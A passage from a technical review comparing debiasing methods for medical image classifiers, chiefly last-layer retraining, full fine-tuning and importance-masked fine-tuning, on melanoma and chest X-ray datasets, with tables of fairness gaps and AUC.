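
| Network and test images | Untouched | All layers, balanced images | All layers, penalty | All layers, both | Last layer |
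|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Fitzpatrick-17k | 0.159 ± 0.007 | 0.160 ± 0.011 | 0.131 ± 0.012 | 0.123 ± 0.012 | 0.113 ± 0.014 |
| ResNet-50, DDI | 0.113 ± 0.025 | 0.141 ± 0.022 | 0.126 ± 0.034 | 0.128 ± 0.038 | 0.088 ± 0.043 |
| EfficientNet, Fitzpatrick-17k | 0.047 ± 0.007 | 0.053 ± 0.012 | 0.032 ± 0.012 | 0.029 ± 0.015 | 0.028 ± 0.009 |
| EfficientNet, DDI | 0.101 ± 0.014 | 0.121 ± 0.022 | 0.119 ± 0.007 | 0.109 ± 0.022 | 0.055 ± 0.023 |
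| ResNet-50, Atlas | 0.031 ± 0.010 | 0.022 ± 0.006 | 0.041 ± 0.018 | 0.040 ± 0.019 | 0.024 ± 0.003 |
| ResNet-50, PAD-UFES-20 | 0.036 ± 0.014 | 0.035 ± 0.020 | 0.036 ± 0.030 | 0.051 ± 0.031 | 0.031 ± 0.018 |
| EfficientNet, Atlas | 0.013 ± 0.003 | 0.010 ± 0.006 | 0.018 ± 0.008 | 0.021 ± 0.008 | 0.025 ± 0.013 |
| EfficientNet, PAD-UFES-20 | 0.029 ± 0.026 | 0.023 ± 0.015 | 0.037 ± 0.020 | 0.049 ± 0.032 | 0.041 ± 0.027 |

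In all four skin-tone settings (the first four rows), last-layer retraining gave a smaller gap than any version of full fine-tuning. The lead is clear only for EfficientNet on DDI, where it is more than twice the spread between splits. For EfficientNet on Fitzpatrick-17k, it is a negligible 0.001. Full fine-tuning again widened the gap on DDI, this time in all three versions and with both networks, so the earlier ResNet-50 result was not an accident of one training run. However, most of these increases are about the size of the spread between splits.

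The advantage of last-layer retraining disappears for gender. It had the smallest gap in only one of the four settings and the largest on Atlas with EfficientNet. The models performed fairly similarly for men and women before debiasing, so there was little to correct, and most of the differences are within the noise.

Balanced images alone widened the gap in all four skin-tone settings and narrowed it in all four gender settings, though often by very little. Adding a penalty to balanced images always narrowed the skin-tone gap and widened the gender gap.

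Narrower gaps usually came with a small loss of AUC:

| Network and test images | Untouched | All layers, balanced images | All layers, penalty | All layers, both | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Fitzpatrick-17k | 0.586 ± 0.008 | 0.586 ± 0.009 | 0.589 ± 0.006 | 0.587 ± 0.013 | 0.571 ± 0.016 |
| ResNet-50, DDI | 0.601 ± 0.005 | 0.592 ± 0.008 | 0.587 ± 0.006 | 0.580 ± 0.008 | 0.590 ± 0.013 |
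| EfficientNet, Fitzpatrick-17k | 0.625 ± 0.008 | 0.625 ± 0.009 | 0.610 ± 0.006 | 0.616 ± 0.008 | 0.612 ± 0.008 |
| EfficientNet, DDI | 0.600 ± 0.008 | 0.600 ± 0.009 | 0.594 ± 0.005 | 0.603 ± 0.005 | 0.596 ± 0.012 |
| ResNet-50, Atlas | 0.788 ± 0.005 | 0.788 ± 0.006 | 0.780 ± 0.005 | 0.779 ± 0.006 | 0.774 ± 0.004 |
| ResNet-50, PAD-UFES-20 | 0.717 ± 0.009 | 0.718 ± 0.008 | 0.703 ± 0.017 | 0.702 ± 0.018 | 0.701 ± 0.008 |
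| EfficientNet, Atlas | 0.785 ± 0.003 | 0.784 ± 0.002 | 0.787 ± 0.004 | 0.787 ± 0.003 | 0.785 ± 0.005 |
| EfficientNet, PAD-UFES-20 | 0.599 ± 0.017 | 0.601 ± 0.012 | 0.592 ± 0.012 | 0.594 ± 0.013 | 0.604 ± 0.039 |

In Yan and colleagues' skin experiments, last-layer retraining had the highest AUC of the four debiasing methods in one of eight settings, EfficientNet on PAD-UFES-20, where its spread of 0.039 is much larger than its lead. It had the higher AUC in eight of the 24 possible pairings with a version of full fine-tuning. These results do not support the AUC part of their claim that last-layer retraining "generally yields higher AUC and lower bias" than full fine-tuning, although the claim also covers their chest X-ray experiments.

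None of these losses resembles the collapse in the earlier study. Last-layer retraining lowered AUC by at most 0.016, and the unmodified ResNet-50 had an AUC of 0.717 on PAD-UFES-20, whereas Xue and colleagues reported 0.506. The images and the longer training may account for part of that difference, but a simpler explanation would be that the two studies used the name AUC for different measures.

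Yan and colleagues do not report separate true-positive and false-positive rates for light and dark skin, so it is unclear whether dark-skinned patients benefited when the gap narrowed. The lower AUCs suggest that the gap may have narrowed partly because performance fell for the group the classifier had served better. An AUC of about 0.6 on Fitzpatrick-17k and DDI is also too low for a useful melanoma detector, even if the gap is small.

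### Does full fine-tuning need external images like the test images?

Xue and colleagues' first explanation is that full fine-tuning works only if the test images resemble the external dataset. Atlas seems to fit this explanation, since it is the only test collection of dermoscopic images and the only one where full fine-tuning improved everything.

The pattern does not hold across their other networks. Full fine-tuning improved all three measures on Atlas with ResNet-34 and ResNet-50, but not with ResNet-18 or ResNet-101. Those two networks instead improved on all three measures on Fitzpatrick-17k and DDI, which consist of clinical photographs. The rerun also showed no consistent benefit on Atlas. ResNet-50 had more room to improve on Atlas because its accuracy there without debiasing was unusually low, at 0.574.

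Neither study varied the shift alone. The camera, diseases, share of cancers, skin tones and definition of "malignant" change together from one test collection to the next, and the sensitive attribute also changes between Atlas and DDI. A proper test would keep the model, the loss, the number of external images and the test images fixed while replacing a growing share of the ISIC images with images from the test collection.

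*DDI-CoCo* (2024) comes closer to such a test. Models trained on ISIC 2019 performed unequally across skin tones on DDI, and fine-tuning them on DDI's own images reduced the difference. The models also did better when the lesion contrasted strongly with the surrounding skin, and fine-tuning narrowed that gap too. These results support the idea that relevant images help, but they don't show why, because DDI images introduce new skin tones, new diseases and a new kind of photograph together.

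Differences in disease mix between datasets seem to affect accuracy a good deal by themselves. *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (2024) reports that a skin classifier reached dermatologist-level accuracy on an unfamiliar dataset after its developers adjusted it to the mix of conditions they expected there. Balancing ISIC images by skin tone does not adjust for disease mix.

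Last-layer retraining probably needs relevant images as well. Mao and colleagues took a network trained on ImageNet, a very different dataset from CelebA, and fitted only a new last layer to recognise blond hair. With unbalanced CelebA images, the test gap between men and women was 0.412. Balanced images and a penalty reduced it to 0.062, but weighted accuracy fell from 87.1% to 84.1%. The retraining and test images both came from CelebA, whereas in the melanoma studies they came from different collections.

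### Does the last layer need well-separated features?

Xue and colleagues' second explanation is that a new last layer works only if the extractor has captured the core features well and separated them from the biased ones. Otherwise, the layer may satisfy the fairness penalty by using features that have little to do with either the disease or the attribute. They cited the low AUC on Atlas as evidence. But unlike full fine-tuning, their last-layer method started from a new layer and probably used a different loss, so the low AUC alone does not show that the features were at fault.

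A later experiment supports the first half of the explanation. In *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026) froze four networks and fitted new linear layers to their features. One was a ResNet-50 trained on skin-cancer images, including ISIC 2019, so it was similar to the melanoma models above. DermLIP and MONET were trained on dermatology images and text, and DINOv3 on general photographs. The new layers had to sort images from another collection, SCIN, into seven categories, most of them unrelated to cancer. Guessing would give a balanced accuracy of about 0.14.

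| Frozen network | Neighbour score | New layer, all training images | New layer, ten images per category |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained on skin cancer | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| DermLIP | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| MONET | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| DINOv3 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.32 |

The neighbour score does not require a fitted layer. For each image, Kunwor and colleagues found the ten images with the most similar features, calculated the share with the same label, and subtracted the share expected by chance. The cancer network scored 0.42 on cancer images, the highest of the four, but only 0.06 on SCIN. Its features hardly grouped the new conditions, and a new last layer could not make up for that. Across the four networks, the neighbour score correlated with accuracy at 0.90, but four networks are too few to show more than a tendency, and they also differed in design and amount of pretraining.

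The second half of the explanation, that the core features must be separate from the biased ones, is plausible given the mixed features Le and colleagues found in their ISIC model, but it remains untested on these collections. Kunwor and colleagues measured how well features separate diseases, but not how much the same features also respond to skin tone. On DDI, the cancer network's balanced accuracy differed by 0.14 between the best and worst skin-tone groups (95% interval 0.03 to 0.28). Its balanced accuracy was lowest for the group with the lightest skin, while DINOv3's was lowest for the group with the darkest.

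Poor features would favor full fine-tuning, which can change them, but in the rerun, full fine-tuning with balanced images and a penalty never raised AUC by more than 0.003 over the untouched model. The external images came from ISIC, the same pool as the original training data, so they could add little new information about clinical or smartphone photographs.

Refitting only the last layer on some labelled images from the test collection and testing it on others would help separate the two explanations. A large rise in AUC would mean that the ISIC-trained extractor already had usable features and that the external images were the main obstacle. If AUC stayed near 0.6 even with plenty of labelled images, the extractor would need to change.

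## Chest X-ray classifiers moved between hospitals

The melanoma classifiers had AUCs of only about 0.6 on clinical photographs, so neither debiasing method started with a good model. Chest X-rays vary less between hospitals, and classifiers trained at one hospital usually still work at another. Yan and colleagues also ran their five-fold comparison on X-rays, using classifiers that detect pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall).

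### The three collections

They trained two convolutional networks, a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121, on frontal X-rays from the MIMIC-CXR collection, with "No Findings" as the negative class. Each fold had 61,502 training images and 15,376 held-out images, and they drew the external dataset from the held-out images. Balancing these by gender left 14,950 images, and balancing them by age, with patients split at 65, left 10,360. They also tested the models on 21,040 images from CheXpert and 10,815 from NIH.

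Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, describe the full collections:

| Collection | Location | Women | Aged 60 or over | Pneumothorax | No finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Boston | 47.8% | 55.1% | 3.4% | 39.8% |
| CheXpert | Stanford | 40.7% | 55.0% | 8.7% | 10.0% |
| NIH | Bethesda | 43.5% | 23.6% | 4.7% | 53.8% |

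Pneumothorax therefore makes up about 8% of images with one of the two labels in MIMIC-CXR and NIH, but 47% in CheXpert. The proportions in Yan and colleagues' selections may differ somewhat.

### Results for age

The first table gives the equalised-odds gap and the second gives the AUC, each with the standard deviation across folds. "Both" means balanced images and a fairness penalty, which last-layer retraining also used.

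| Attribute, network and test images | Untouched | All layers, balanced images | All layers, penalty | All layers, both | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, ResNet-50, CheXpert | 0.051 ± 0.011 | 0.050 ± 0.009 | 0.045 ± 0.006 | 0.044 ± 0.005 | 0.056 ± 0.015 |
| Age, ResNet-50, NIH | 0.078 ± 0.018 | 0.071 ± 0.016 | 0.077 ± 0.011 | 0.071 ± 0.013 | 0.081 ± 0.004 |
| Age, DenseNet, CheXpert | 0.048 ± 0.011 | 0.052 ± 0.008 | 0.044 ± 0.009 | 0.045 ± 0.010 | 0.061 ± 0.006 |
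| Age, DenseNet, NIH | 0.065 ± 0.013 | 0.068 ± 0.015 | 0.065 ± 0.024 | 0.062 ± 0.027 | 0.061 ± 0.009 |
| Gender, ResNet-50, CheXpert | 0.013 ± 0.007 | 0.014 ± 0.008 | 0.012 ± 0.007 | 0.014 ± 0.008 | 0.009 ± 0.004 |
| Gender, ResNet-50, NIH | 0.041 ± 0.016 | 0.041 ± 0.015 | 0.038 ± 0.014 | 0.041 ± 0.014 | 0.048 ± 0.012 |
| Gender, DenseNet, CheXpert | 0.010 ± 0.005 | 0.011 ± 0.007 | 0.011 ± 0.006 | 0.014 ± 0.008 | 0.011 ± 0.006 |
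| Gender, DenseNet, NIH | 0.027 ± 0.007 | 0.030 ± 0.007 | 0.027 ± 0.008 | 0.029 ± 0.006 | 0.029 ± 0.009 |

| Attribute, network and test images | Untouched | All layers, balanced images | All layers, penalty | All layers, both | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, ResNet-50, CheXpert | 0.871 ± 0.005 | 0.871 ± 0.006 | 0.865 ± 0.007 | 0.869 ± 0.006 | 0.867 ± 0.014 |
| Age, ResNet-50, NIH | 0.785 ± 0.012 | 0.786 ± 0.011 | 0.790 ± 0.011 | 0.788 ± 0.011 | 0.782 ± 0.007 |
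| Age, DenseNet, CheXpert | 0.880 ± 0.006 | 0.879 ± 0.004 | 0.875 ± 0.005 | 0.877 ± 0.004 | 0.869 ± 0.007 |
| Age, DenseNet, NIH | 0.803 ± 0.005 | 0.799 ± 0.004 | 0.799 ± 0.005 | 0.799 ± 0.006 | 0.801 ± 0.004 |
| Gender, ResNet-50, CheXpert | 0.871 ± 0.005 | 0.865 ± 0.009 | 0.867 ± 0.007 | 0.865 ± 0.009 | 0.880 ± 0.006 |
| Gender, ResNet-50, NIH | 0.785 ± 0.012 | 0.789 ± 0.011 | 0.789 ± 0.011 | 0.790 ± 0.011 | 0.786 ± 0.008 |
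| Gender, DenseNet, CheXpert | 0.880 ± 0.006 | 0.880 ± 0.006 | 0.879 ± 0.004 | 0.878 ± 0.005 | 0.884 ± 0.004 |
| Gender, DenseNet, NIH | 0.803 ± 0.005 | 0.801 ± 0.005 | 0.801 ± 0.005 | 0.802 ± 0.005 | 0.795 ± 0.006 |

Last-layer retraining had the smallest skin-tone gap in all four settings. In three of them it also had the largest age gap, larger than the untouched model's, and in the fourth it had the smallest by only 0.001. Full fine-tuning with balanced images and a penalty narrowed the age gap in all four settings, and AUC fell by at most 0.004.

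Most of these differences are roughly as large as the spread between folds. The clearest difference is for DenseNet on CheXpert, where the gap was 0.061 after last-layer retraining and 0.045 after full fine-tuning with both changes.

Statistical parity difference points the same way. On CheXpert with ResNet-50, last-layer retraining raised it from 0.109 to 0.119, and full fine-tuning with both changes lowered it to 0.098. Neither method should bring it to zero, however. If π₀ and π₁ are the shares of each age group with pneumothorax, the signed difference is

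π₀(TPR₀ − TPR₁) + (1 − π₀)(FPR₀ − FPR₁) + (π₀ − π₁)(TPR₁ − FPR₁)

The first two terms together cannot exceed the larger of the two differences in error rates. Here the statistical parity difference is more than twice the equalised-odds gap, so part of it must come from the last term, which means that pneumothorax is more common in one age group.

The age result is the opposite of the skin-tone result, and the reason is uncertain. The X-ray extractor may mix signs of age with signs of disease, in which case a new last layer could not separate them. That would fit Yan and colleagues' finding that the weights most responsible for age bias lie in the deeper layers. Full fine-tuning may also have transferred better because the external and test images were the same kind of image. The skin and X-ray experiments differ in both respects, and also in the disease and the quality of the starting model.

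### Results for gender

Last-layer retraining did best for gender on CheXpert. With ResNet-50, it raised AUC from 0.871 to 0.880 and cut the gender gap from 0.013 to 0.009, while every version of full fine-tuning lowered AUC. It also had the highest AUC on CheXpert with DenseNet.

The benefit on CheXpert did not carry over to NIH, where last-layer retraining widened the ResNet-50 gap from 0.041 to 0.048 and lowered DenseNet's AUC from 0.803 to 0.795. The gap on CheXpert also narrowed by less than the spread between folds, and the model had little gender bias before retraining.

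The higher AUC may have little to do with debiasing. Balancing by gender kept 97% of the held-out images, so the gender refit was close to ordinary last-layer retraining on new data. The age refit used a third fewer images and a different penalty, and its AUC on the same CheXpert images was only 0.867.

Across all eight X-ray settings, last-layer retraining had a higher AUC than full fine-tuning in 10 of 24 pairings and a smaller gap in 8, with 3 ties. Yan and colleagues' general claim that last-layer retraining gives higher AUC and lower bias therefore also fails on X-rays.

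### Separating the layers from the loss

Averaging the settings makes it easier to compare the effects of balancing, the penalty and the choice of layers.

| What they trained | Age: equalised-odds gap | Age: statistical parity difference | Age: AUC | Gender: equalised-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 0.061 | 0.091 | 0.835 | 0.023 |
| All layers, balanced images | 0.060 | 0.091 | 0.834 | 0.024 |
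| All layers, penalty | 0.058 | 0.078 | 0.832 | 0.022 |
| All layers, both | 0.056 | 0.078 | 0.833 | 0.025 |
| Last layer, both | 0.065 | 0.103 | 0.830 | 0.024 |

For age, balancing the images alone left the average gap almost unchanged. Adding a penalty while training on the balanced images narrowed the gap by about 0.005, and restricting training to the last layer widened it by about 0.009. The choice of layers therefore seems to matter more than the penalty here, though both effects are small. For gender, none of the changes made a consistent difference.

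The last two rows also differ in that last-layer retraining discards the old last layer, while full fine-tuning keeps it. This difference probably does not explain the result. When Yan and colleagues tested their own method, which also updates the extractor, the age gap on CheXpert was 0.043 with a completely new last layer and 0.044 with the old one.

The penalty's formula may limit its effect because it compares groups by the average logarithm of the predicted probability. On this scale, two healthy patients with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.001 differ by 2.3, while two with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 differ by 0.8. Much of the penalty's effect can therefore fall on patients whom the model would call healthy anyway, even though the equalised-odds gap depends on which patients cross the cut-off.

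### Fine-tuning on the penalty alone

In *Debiasing Deep Chest X-Ray Classifiers using Intra- and Post-processing Methods*, Marcinkevičs, Ozkan and Vogt (2022) dropped the classification loss and updated every layer to minimize only a bias penalty. The penalty is the difference between two groups in the average predicted probability of disease among patients who have it. Because this loss does not measure accuracy, they checked balanced accuracy after each epoch and kept the least biased version that stayed above a chosen minimum.

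They also tried pruning, which switches off the units that contribute most to the bias. A third approach, equalised-odds post-processing, leaves the network unchanged and changes some of its answers according to the patient's group, so it can only be used when each new patient's group is known.

They debiased two networks trained on MIMIC-CXR, using held-out images from the same collection. One task was to detect an enlarged cardiomediastinum (a widened central area of the chest), with sex as the sensitive attribute. The other was to detect pneumonia, comparing white patients with Hispanic or Latino patients. Each cell gives the average difference in true-positive rate over 20 random splits, followed by balanced accuracy.

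| Task and network | Before | All layers, penalty only | Pruning | Post-processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, VGG-16 | −0.05 ± 0.02 / 0.77 | −0.01 ± 0.04 / 0.76 | 0.00 ± 0.02 / 0.76 | 0.01 ± 0.03 / 0.75 |
| Sex, ResNet-18 | −0.05 ± 0.04 / 0.76 | 0.00 ± 0.03 / 0.76 | −0.01 ± 0.03 / 0.74 | 0.01 ± 0.03 / 0.74 |
| Ethnicity, VGG-16 | −0.14 ± 0.04 / 0.73 | −0.08 ± 0.06 / 0.71 | −0.09 ± 0.05 / 0.71 | 0.00 ± 0.06 / 0.70 |
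| Ethnicity, ResNet-18 | −0.14 ± 0.05 / 0.73 | −0.11 ± 0.05 / 0.73 | −0.11 ± 0.05 / 0.70 | −0.01 ± 0.06 / 0.70 |

These averages keep the sign of each difference, so splits that favour opposite groups can cancel out. With an average of −0.01 and a spread of 0.04, a typical split still has a difference of about 0.03 in either direction. The improvement for sex is therefore real but smaller than it appears in the table.

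Fine-tuning removed less than half of the ethnicity difference with VGG-16 and about a fifth with ResNet-18. Marcinkevičs and colleagues suggested that the method overfitted, since the task had only about 1,000 validation images, and that ethnicity may be harder to detect from an X-ray than sex. They recommend post-processing or retraining from scratch when the starting bias is large and there are few images.

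Yan and colleagues also tested this method. For age on CheXpert with ResNet-50, it reached the same gap (0.044) as full fine-tuning with balanced images and a penalty, but a lower AUC (0.862 compared with 0.869). Keeping the classification loss seems to have preserved the classifier's performance without making it less fair.

### Fairness at one hospital and the next

Marcinkevičs and colleagues debiased and tested their models on the same dataset, so it is unclear whether the improvement would hold at another hospital. Yang and colleagues examined this with 3,456 DenseNet-121 models trained on MIMIC-CXR. They varied the diagnosis, the sensitive attribute, the training method and its settings, then tested the models on five other datasets. For diseases, they measured how much the share of missed cases differed between groups.

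Debiasing worked well within MIMIC-CXR. Standard training to detect cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) left a gap of about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80–100. Methods such as Group DRO could close this gap while keeping a similar AUC.

A model's AUC at its training hospital was a good guide to its AUC at other hospitals, but the same was not reliably true of fairness. For fluid around the lungs, with age as the attribute, the fairness gaps at the training hospital and at other hospitals had a correlation of 0.98. For pneumothorax, with groups defined by both sex and race, the correlation was −0.50, so models that were fairer at the training hospital tended to be less fair elsewhere. Of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and attribute, five had negative correlations and three had positive correlations below 0.5.

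For example, Yang and colleagues trained a model on CheXpert to recognise X-rays with no disease, so a false positive meant calling a sick patient healthy. The false-positive rates for men and women differed by only 0.1 percentage points on CheXpert. On MIMIC-CXR, the rate was 3.9 points higher for women and 0.8 points higher for men, widening the gap to 3.2 points.

Yang and colleagues compared several rules for choosing a model when a developer has data only from the original hospital. Choosing the model whose features contained the least information about the patient's group gave better fairness at other hospitals than choosing the model with the smallest fairness gap at the original hospital. The training method that did best on average was an adversarial one that removes group information from the features.

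This favours changing the extractor, but Yang and colleagues trained whole networks on the full dataset rather than repairing finished models with a small external set. They also found that, in the no-disease task, fairer models had worse average precision and larger differences between groups in how well predicted probabilities matched actual disease rates.

### Newer medical models

Later work with a model pretrained on many X-rays complicates the rule about group information. Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, froze the Rad-DINO extractor and trained three kinds of classifier on MIMIC-CXR. The simplest was a linear last layer, and the largest added a module with about 38 million weights that uses features from four depths of the network.

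The larger module improved AUC for all eight labels, including an increase from 0.886 to 0.940 for pneumothorax. Differences between groups shrank for some diagnoses and grew for others. When the module used only early layers, its features contained the least information about race, yet it produced some of the largest differences between groups. Yang and colleagues' rule may still hold on average, since they compared far more models and tested them at other hospitals.

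In *From Detection to Mitigation*, Mottez, Fay and colleagues (2025) also kept the extractor frozen, but replaced the last layer with boosted decision trees, which can fit non-linear patterns. On CheXpert, these trees reduced differences between sexes, age groups and races. Logistic regression worked for sex and age but less well for race. The trees matched or beat several debiasing methods that retrained the whole network, while fitting about 20,000 parameters instead of 8 million. They also reduced the differences on MIMIC-CXR when combined with a method that picks the most uncertain images for labelling.

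The success with age does not necessarily contradict Yan and colleagues, because Mottez and colleagues studied other diseases and measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which depends on how common a disease is. A model that guesses at random gets a score equal to the disease's share of the images. The four diseases were on average 6 points more common in patients over 70, so random guessing would produce an age gap of about 6 points, more than the 4.1 that Mottez and colleagues measured before debiasing.

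Evidence on full fine-tuning of newer models is thinner. Sun, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Analysis of CLIP-Based Foundation Models for X-Ray Image Classification*, adapted CLIP-type models to six diseases using 1,200 NIH images balanced by age and gender. Full fine-tuning raised accuracy but widened group differences for every model except GLoRIA, whose equalised-odds gap for gender fell from 2.9% to 1.4%. They reported no group differences for last-layer retraining. Their test set had only about 20 men and 20 women per disease, so one more correct answer could change a true-positive rate by five percentage points.

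*Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) offers an indirect comparison. It describes earlier tests of the MedImageInsight model on pneumonia, in which training only a last layer left more bias than LoRA, a method that makes small, restricted changes inside the extractor.

*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) argues that the number of layers updated may matter less than the training objective. It cites work on tissue slides that kept the features frozen and added a projection. This lowered the AUC for identifying the source hospital from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUC for disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961.

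*Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes a vision transformer that had learned to use annotations in the corners of chest X-rays. Its developers fine-tuned all 12 layers on X-rays annotated in the same way, and the model still relied on the annotations in 121 of 123 affected images. As with gender and eyebags, the annotations still helped to predict the label, so fine-tuning did not discourage the model from using them.

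Chest drains cause a similar problem for pneumothorax classifiers. Doctors insert them to treat the condition, so a model that relies on drains can miss untreated patients. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* notes that classifiers do worse on images without drains, and balancing by age or gender would not correct this. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) found that a classifier built on MedImageInsight was overconfident when a drain was present and underconfident when it was absent. Correcting the classifier's probabilities for each group, without changing the extractor, beat all the other methods tested by a large margin.

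## Updating chosen layers or weights instead of all or only the last

Between full fine-tuning and last-layer retraining, a developer can update a single block of layers, give every weight its own step size, or limit how far the weights move from their old values. Each method is meant to correct the part of the network that causes the errors without disturbing the rest, so the developer needs a way to find that part.

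### Tuning one block at a time

In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) divided a ResNet into three or four blocks of convolutional layers and a last layer. They trained the network on a large source dataset, then fine-tuned each block separately on a few labelled images from a different target dataset, keeping all other weights fixed. They also fine-tuned the whole network on the same images. The figures are accuracies in percent on new target images.

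| Target images | Best part to tune | Before | Best part only | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with blur, noise or other corruption | First block | 52.6 | 82.8 | 79.9 |
| ImageNet with similar corruption | First block | 18.2 | 51.6 | 50.7 |
| Living-17, new subtypes of 17 animals | A middle block | 80.7 | 93.2 | 92.8 |
| Entity-30, new subtypes of 30 classes | A middle block | 58.6 | 81.2 | 79.3 |
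| CIFAR-10 with the class labels swapped | Last layer | 0 | 93.8 | 85.9 |
| Waterbirds, group-balanced | Last layer | 31.7 | 89.9 | 88.0 |
| CelebA hair colour, group-balanced | Last layer | 27.8 | 86.2 | 82.2 |

Lee and colleagues explain the pattern by where the change occurs. Corruption alters the pixels but not the objects they depict, so the early layers need to adapt. Swapping the labels doesn't change the images, only which label the features correspond to. A spurious correlation is similar to a label swap if the extractor already represents both the bird and the background, because then only the weights on those features are wrong.

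The last two rows are a matched comparison, which most debiasing studies lack. Both methods started from the same biased network and used the same 400 images, 100 from each group. Tuning the last layer scored 4.0 points higher on CelebA, about 2.6 times the standard error of the difference, but only 1.9 points higher on Waterbirds, about one standard error. The paper describes all the figures as average accuracies, but these two rows look more like worst-group accuracies. Before tuning, the accuracies were 31.7% and 27.8%, well below the 50% expected from guessing between two classes.

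In Basu and colleagues' matched comparison on CelebA, full fine-tuning did better by 4.9 points. They used 1,387 images per group instead of 100, which may explain the reversal, but they also started from a different network. On corrupted CIFAR-10, the advantage of tuning only the first block over tuning the whole network also shrank as Lee and colleagues added images.

Tuning a single block had a less consistent advantage with CLIP transformers. On satellite images from Africa, with 62 images for tuning, tuning the last three blocks raised accuracy from 41.7% to 46.1%, while full fine-tuning lowered it to 29.2%. With a larger CLIP model, full fine-tuning was slightly better, at 52.9% against 52.4%.

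Trying every block takes one training run per block and extra target images to choose the best block. Lee and colleagues also tested a rule that needs only one run. It scales each layer's learning rate by the size of its gradient divided by the size of its weights. The rule gave the same results as full fine-tuning on Waterbirds and CelebA, so it did not help against spurious correlations, but it beat full fine-tuning on the other five tasks.

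### Why the right layer matters

To test their explanation, Lee and colleagues added random noise to the weights of one block of a CIFAR-10 network, then tuned different parts of the network. When the noise was in the first block, tuning that block restored accuracy to 92.5%, compared with 87.8% for tuning all layers and 33.7% for tuning the last layer. When the noise was in the last layer, tuning that layer gave 91.8%, all layers 91.3% and the first block 37.4%. Last-layer retraining can therefore do little to fix a fault that arises early in the network.

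A two-layer network shows why. Its score is v · φ(Bx), where φ replaces negative numbers with zero. If a corruption multiplies every input by an invertible matrix A, changing the first layer to BA⁻¹ undoes it exactly. Changing v may not be enough. For example, if A reverses the sign of every input, φ sets all the features to zero for any input whose features were all positive, so the score is zero whatever v is. If the labels change sign instead, reversing the sign of v corrects the network. Changing the first layer can't correct it if all the weights in v are positive, because the score can then never be negative.

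Lee and colleagues' main theorem, for a linear network without φ, shows how tuning every layer can be worse than tuning the right one. Suppose the source images vary along two axes, and a single feature with B = (1, 1, 0) and a last-layer weight v = 1 scores them correctly. The target images also vary along a third axis, and their correct score is x₁ + x₂ + x₃, but x₂ is always zero in the few target images available.

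Tuning only the first layer gives B = (1, 1, 1), which is correct everywhere. Full fine-tuning keeps v² − |B|² constant, as in the earlier two-dimensional example, so B cannot grow unless v does. Training ends with v = 1.19 and B = (0.84, 1, 0.84). The score is then correct along the first and third axes but 19% too high along the second, where it was correct before fine-tuning. This is another case of feature distortion. Lee and colleagues proved that, for some shifts and small target sets, full fine-tuning almost certainly never reaches zero error while first-layer tuning does.

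### Scaling the update of each weight

A block contains millions of weights, and some may matter for the bias while others matter for the diagnosis. Xue and colleagues and Yan and colleagues therefore give each weight in their melanoma and X-ray classifiers its own value in a mask. They first estimate how much each weight θᵢ matters for prediction and for bias, by averaging squared gradients over the external dataset:

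I_pred,i = mean of (∂L/∂θᵢ)²

I_bias,i = mean of (∂B/∂θᵢ)²

Here L is the weighted cross-entropy and B is the fairness penalty. A large value means a small change in the weight would change the loss or the penalty a lot.

The ratio of the two then sets the mask. Xue and colleagues use a hard mask, which either updates a weight or freezes it:

Mᵢ = 1 if I_bias,i / I_pred,i > α, and 0 otherwise

They choose α so that a fixed share of weights passes, which was half for ResNet-50. Yan and colleagues use a soft mask, with values between 0 and 1:

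Mᵢ = |tanh(N(I_bias,i) / N(I_pred,i))|

N rescales the importances within each layer to run from 0 to 1. Ratios of 0.1, 1 and 3 give mask values of about 0.10, 0.76 and 0.995. One weakness is that the ratio doesn't reflect the absolute size of the importances, so a weight that hardly matters for either purpose can still get a mask value near 1.

The debiasing has two steps. In the first, the last layer stays fixed and the extractor trains on βL + (1 − β)B with β close to 0, so nearly all the pressure comes from the fairness penalty. The mask scales each gradient gᵢ:

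gᵢ′ = Mᵢgᵢ

In the second step, the extractor stays fixed. Yan and colleagues set last-layer weights to zero if their mask values are at least the layer's average, keep the others, and train the whole layer with β close to 1. Xue and colleagues reset the entire last layer.

Yan and colleagues' version had a smaller equalised-odds gap than last-layer retraining and every version of full fine-tuning in 14 of their 16 skin and X-ray settings, and tied with the best of them in the other two. Its AUC was at least as high as the untouched model's in 15 of the 16. It also worked with fewer images. On Fitzpatrick-17k, about 700 external images were enough to improve both measures, and the results levelled off at around 1,400.

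### What the ablation shows about the mask

Yan and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the method to see what each contributed. These results are for skin tone on Fitzpatrick-17k with ResNet-50 and include the standard deviation across the five splits.

| Version | AUC | Equalised-odds gap |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 0.586 ± 0.008 | 0.159 ± 0.007 |
| Extractor step only | 0.605 ± 0.009 | 0.125 ± 0.010 |
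| Last-layer step only | 0.586 ± 0.005 | 0.146 ± 0.007 |
| Both steps, random mask | 0.615 ± 0.012 | 0.128 ± 0.011 |
| Both steps, hard mask | 0.622 ± 0.002 | 0.102 ± 0.017 |
| Both steps, soft mask, last layer not reset | 0.608 ± 0.019 | 0.103 ± 0.019 |
| Both steps, soft mask, last layer fully reset | 0.619 ± 0.016 | 0.105 ± 0.015 |
| Both steps, soft mask, last layer partly reset | 0.668 ± 0.013 | 0.096 ± 0.026 |

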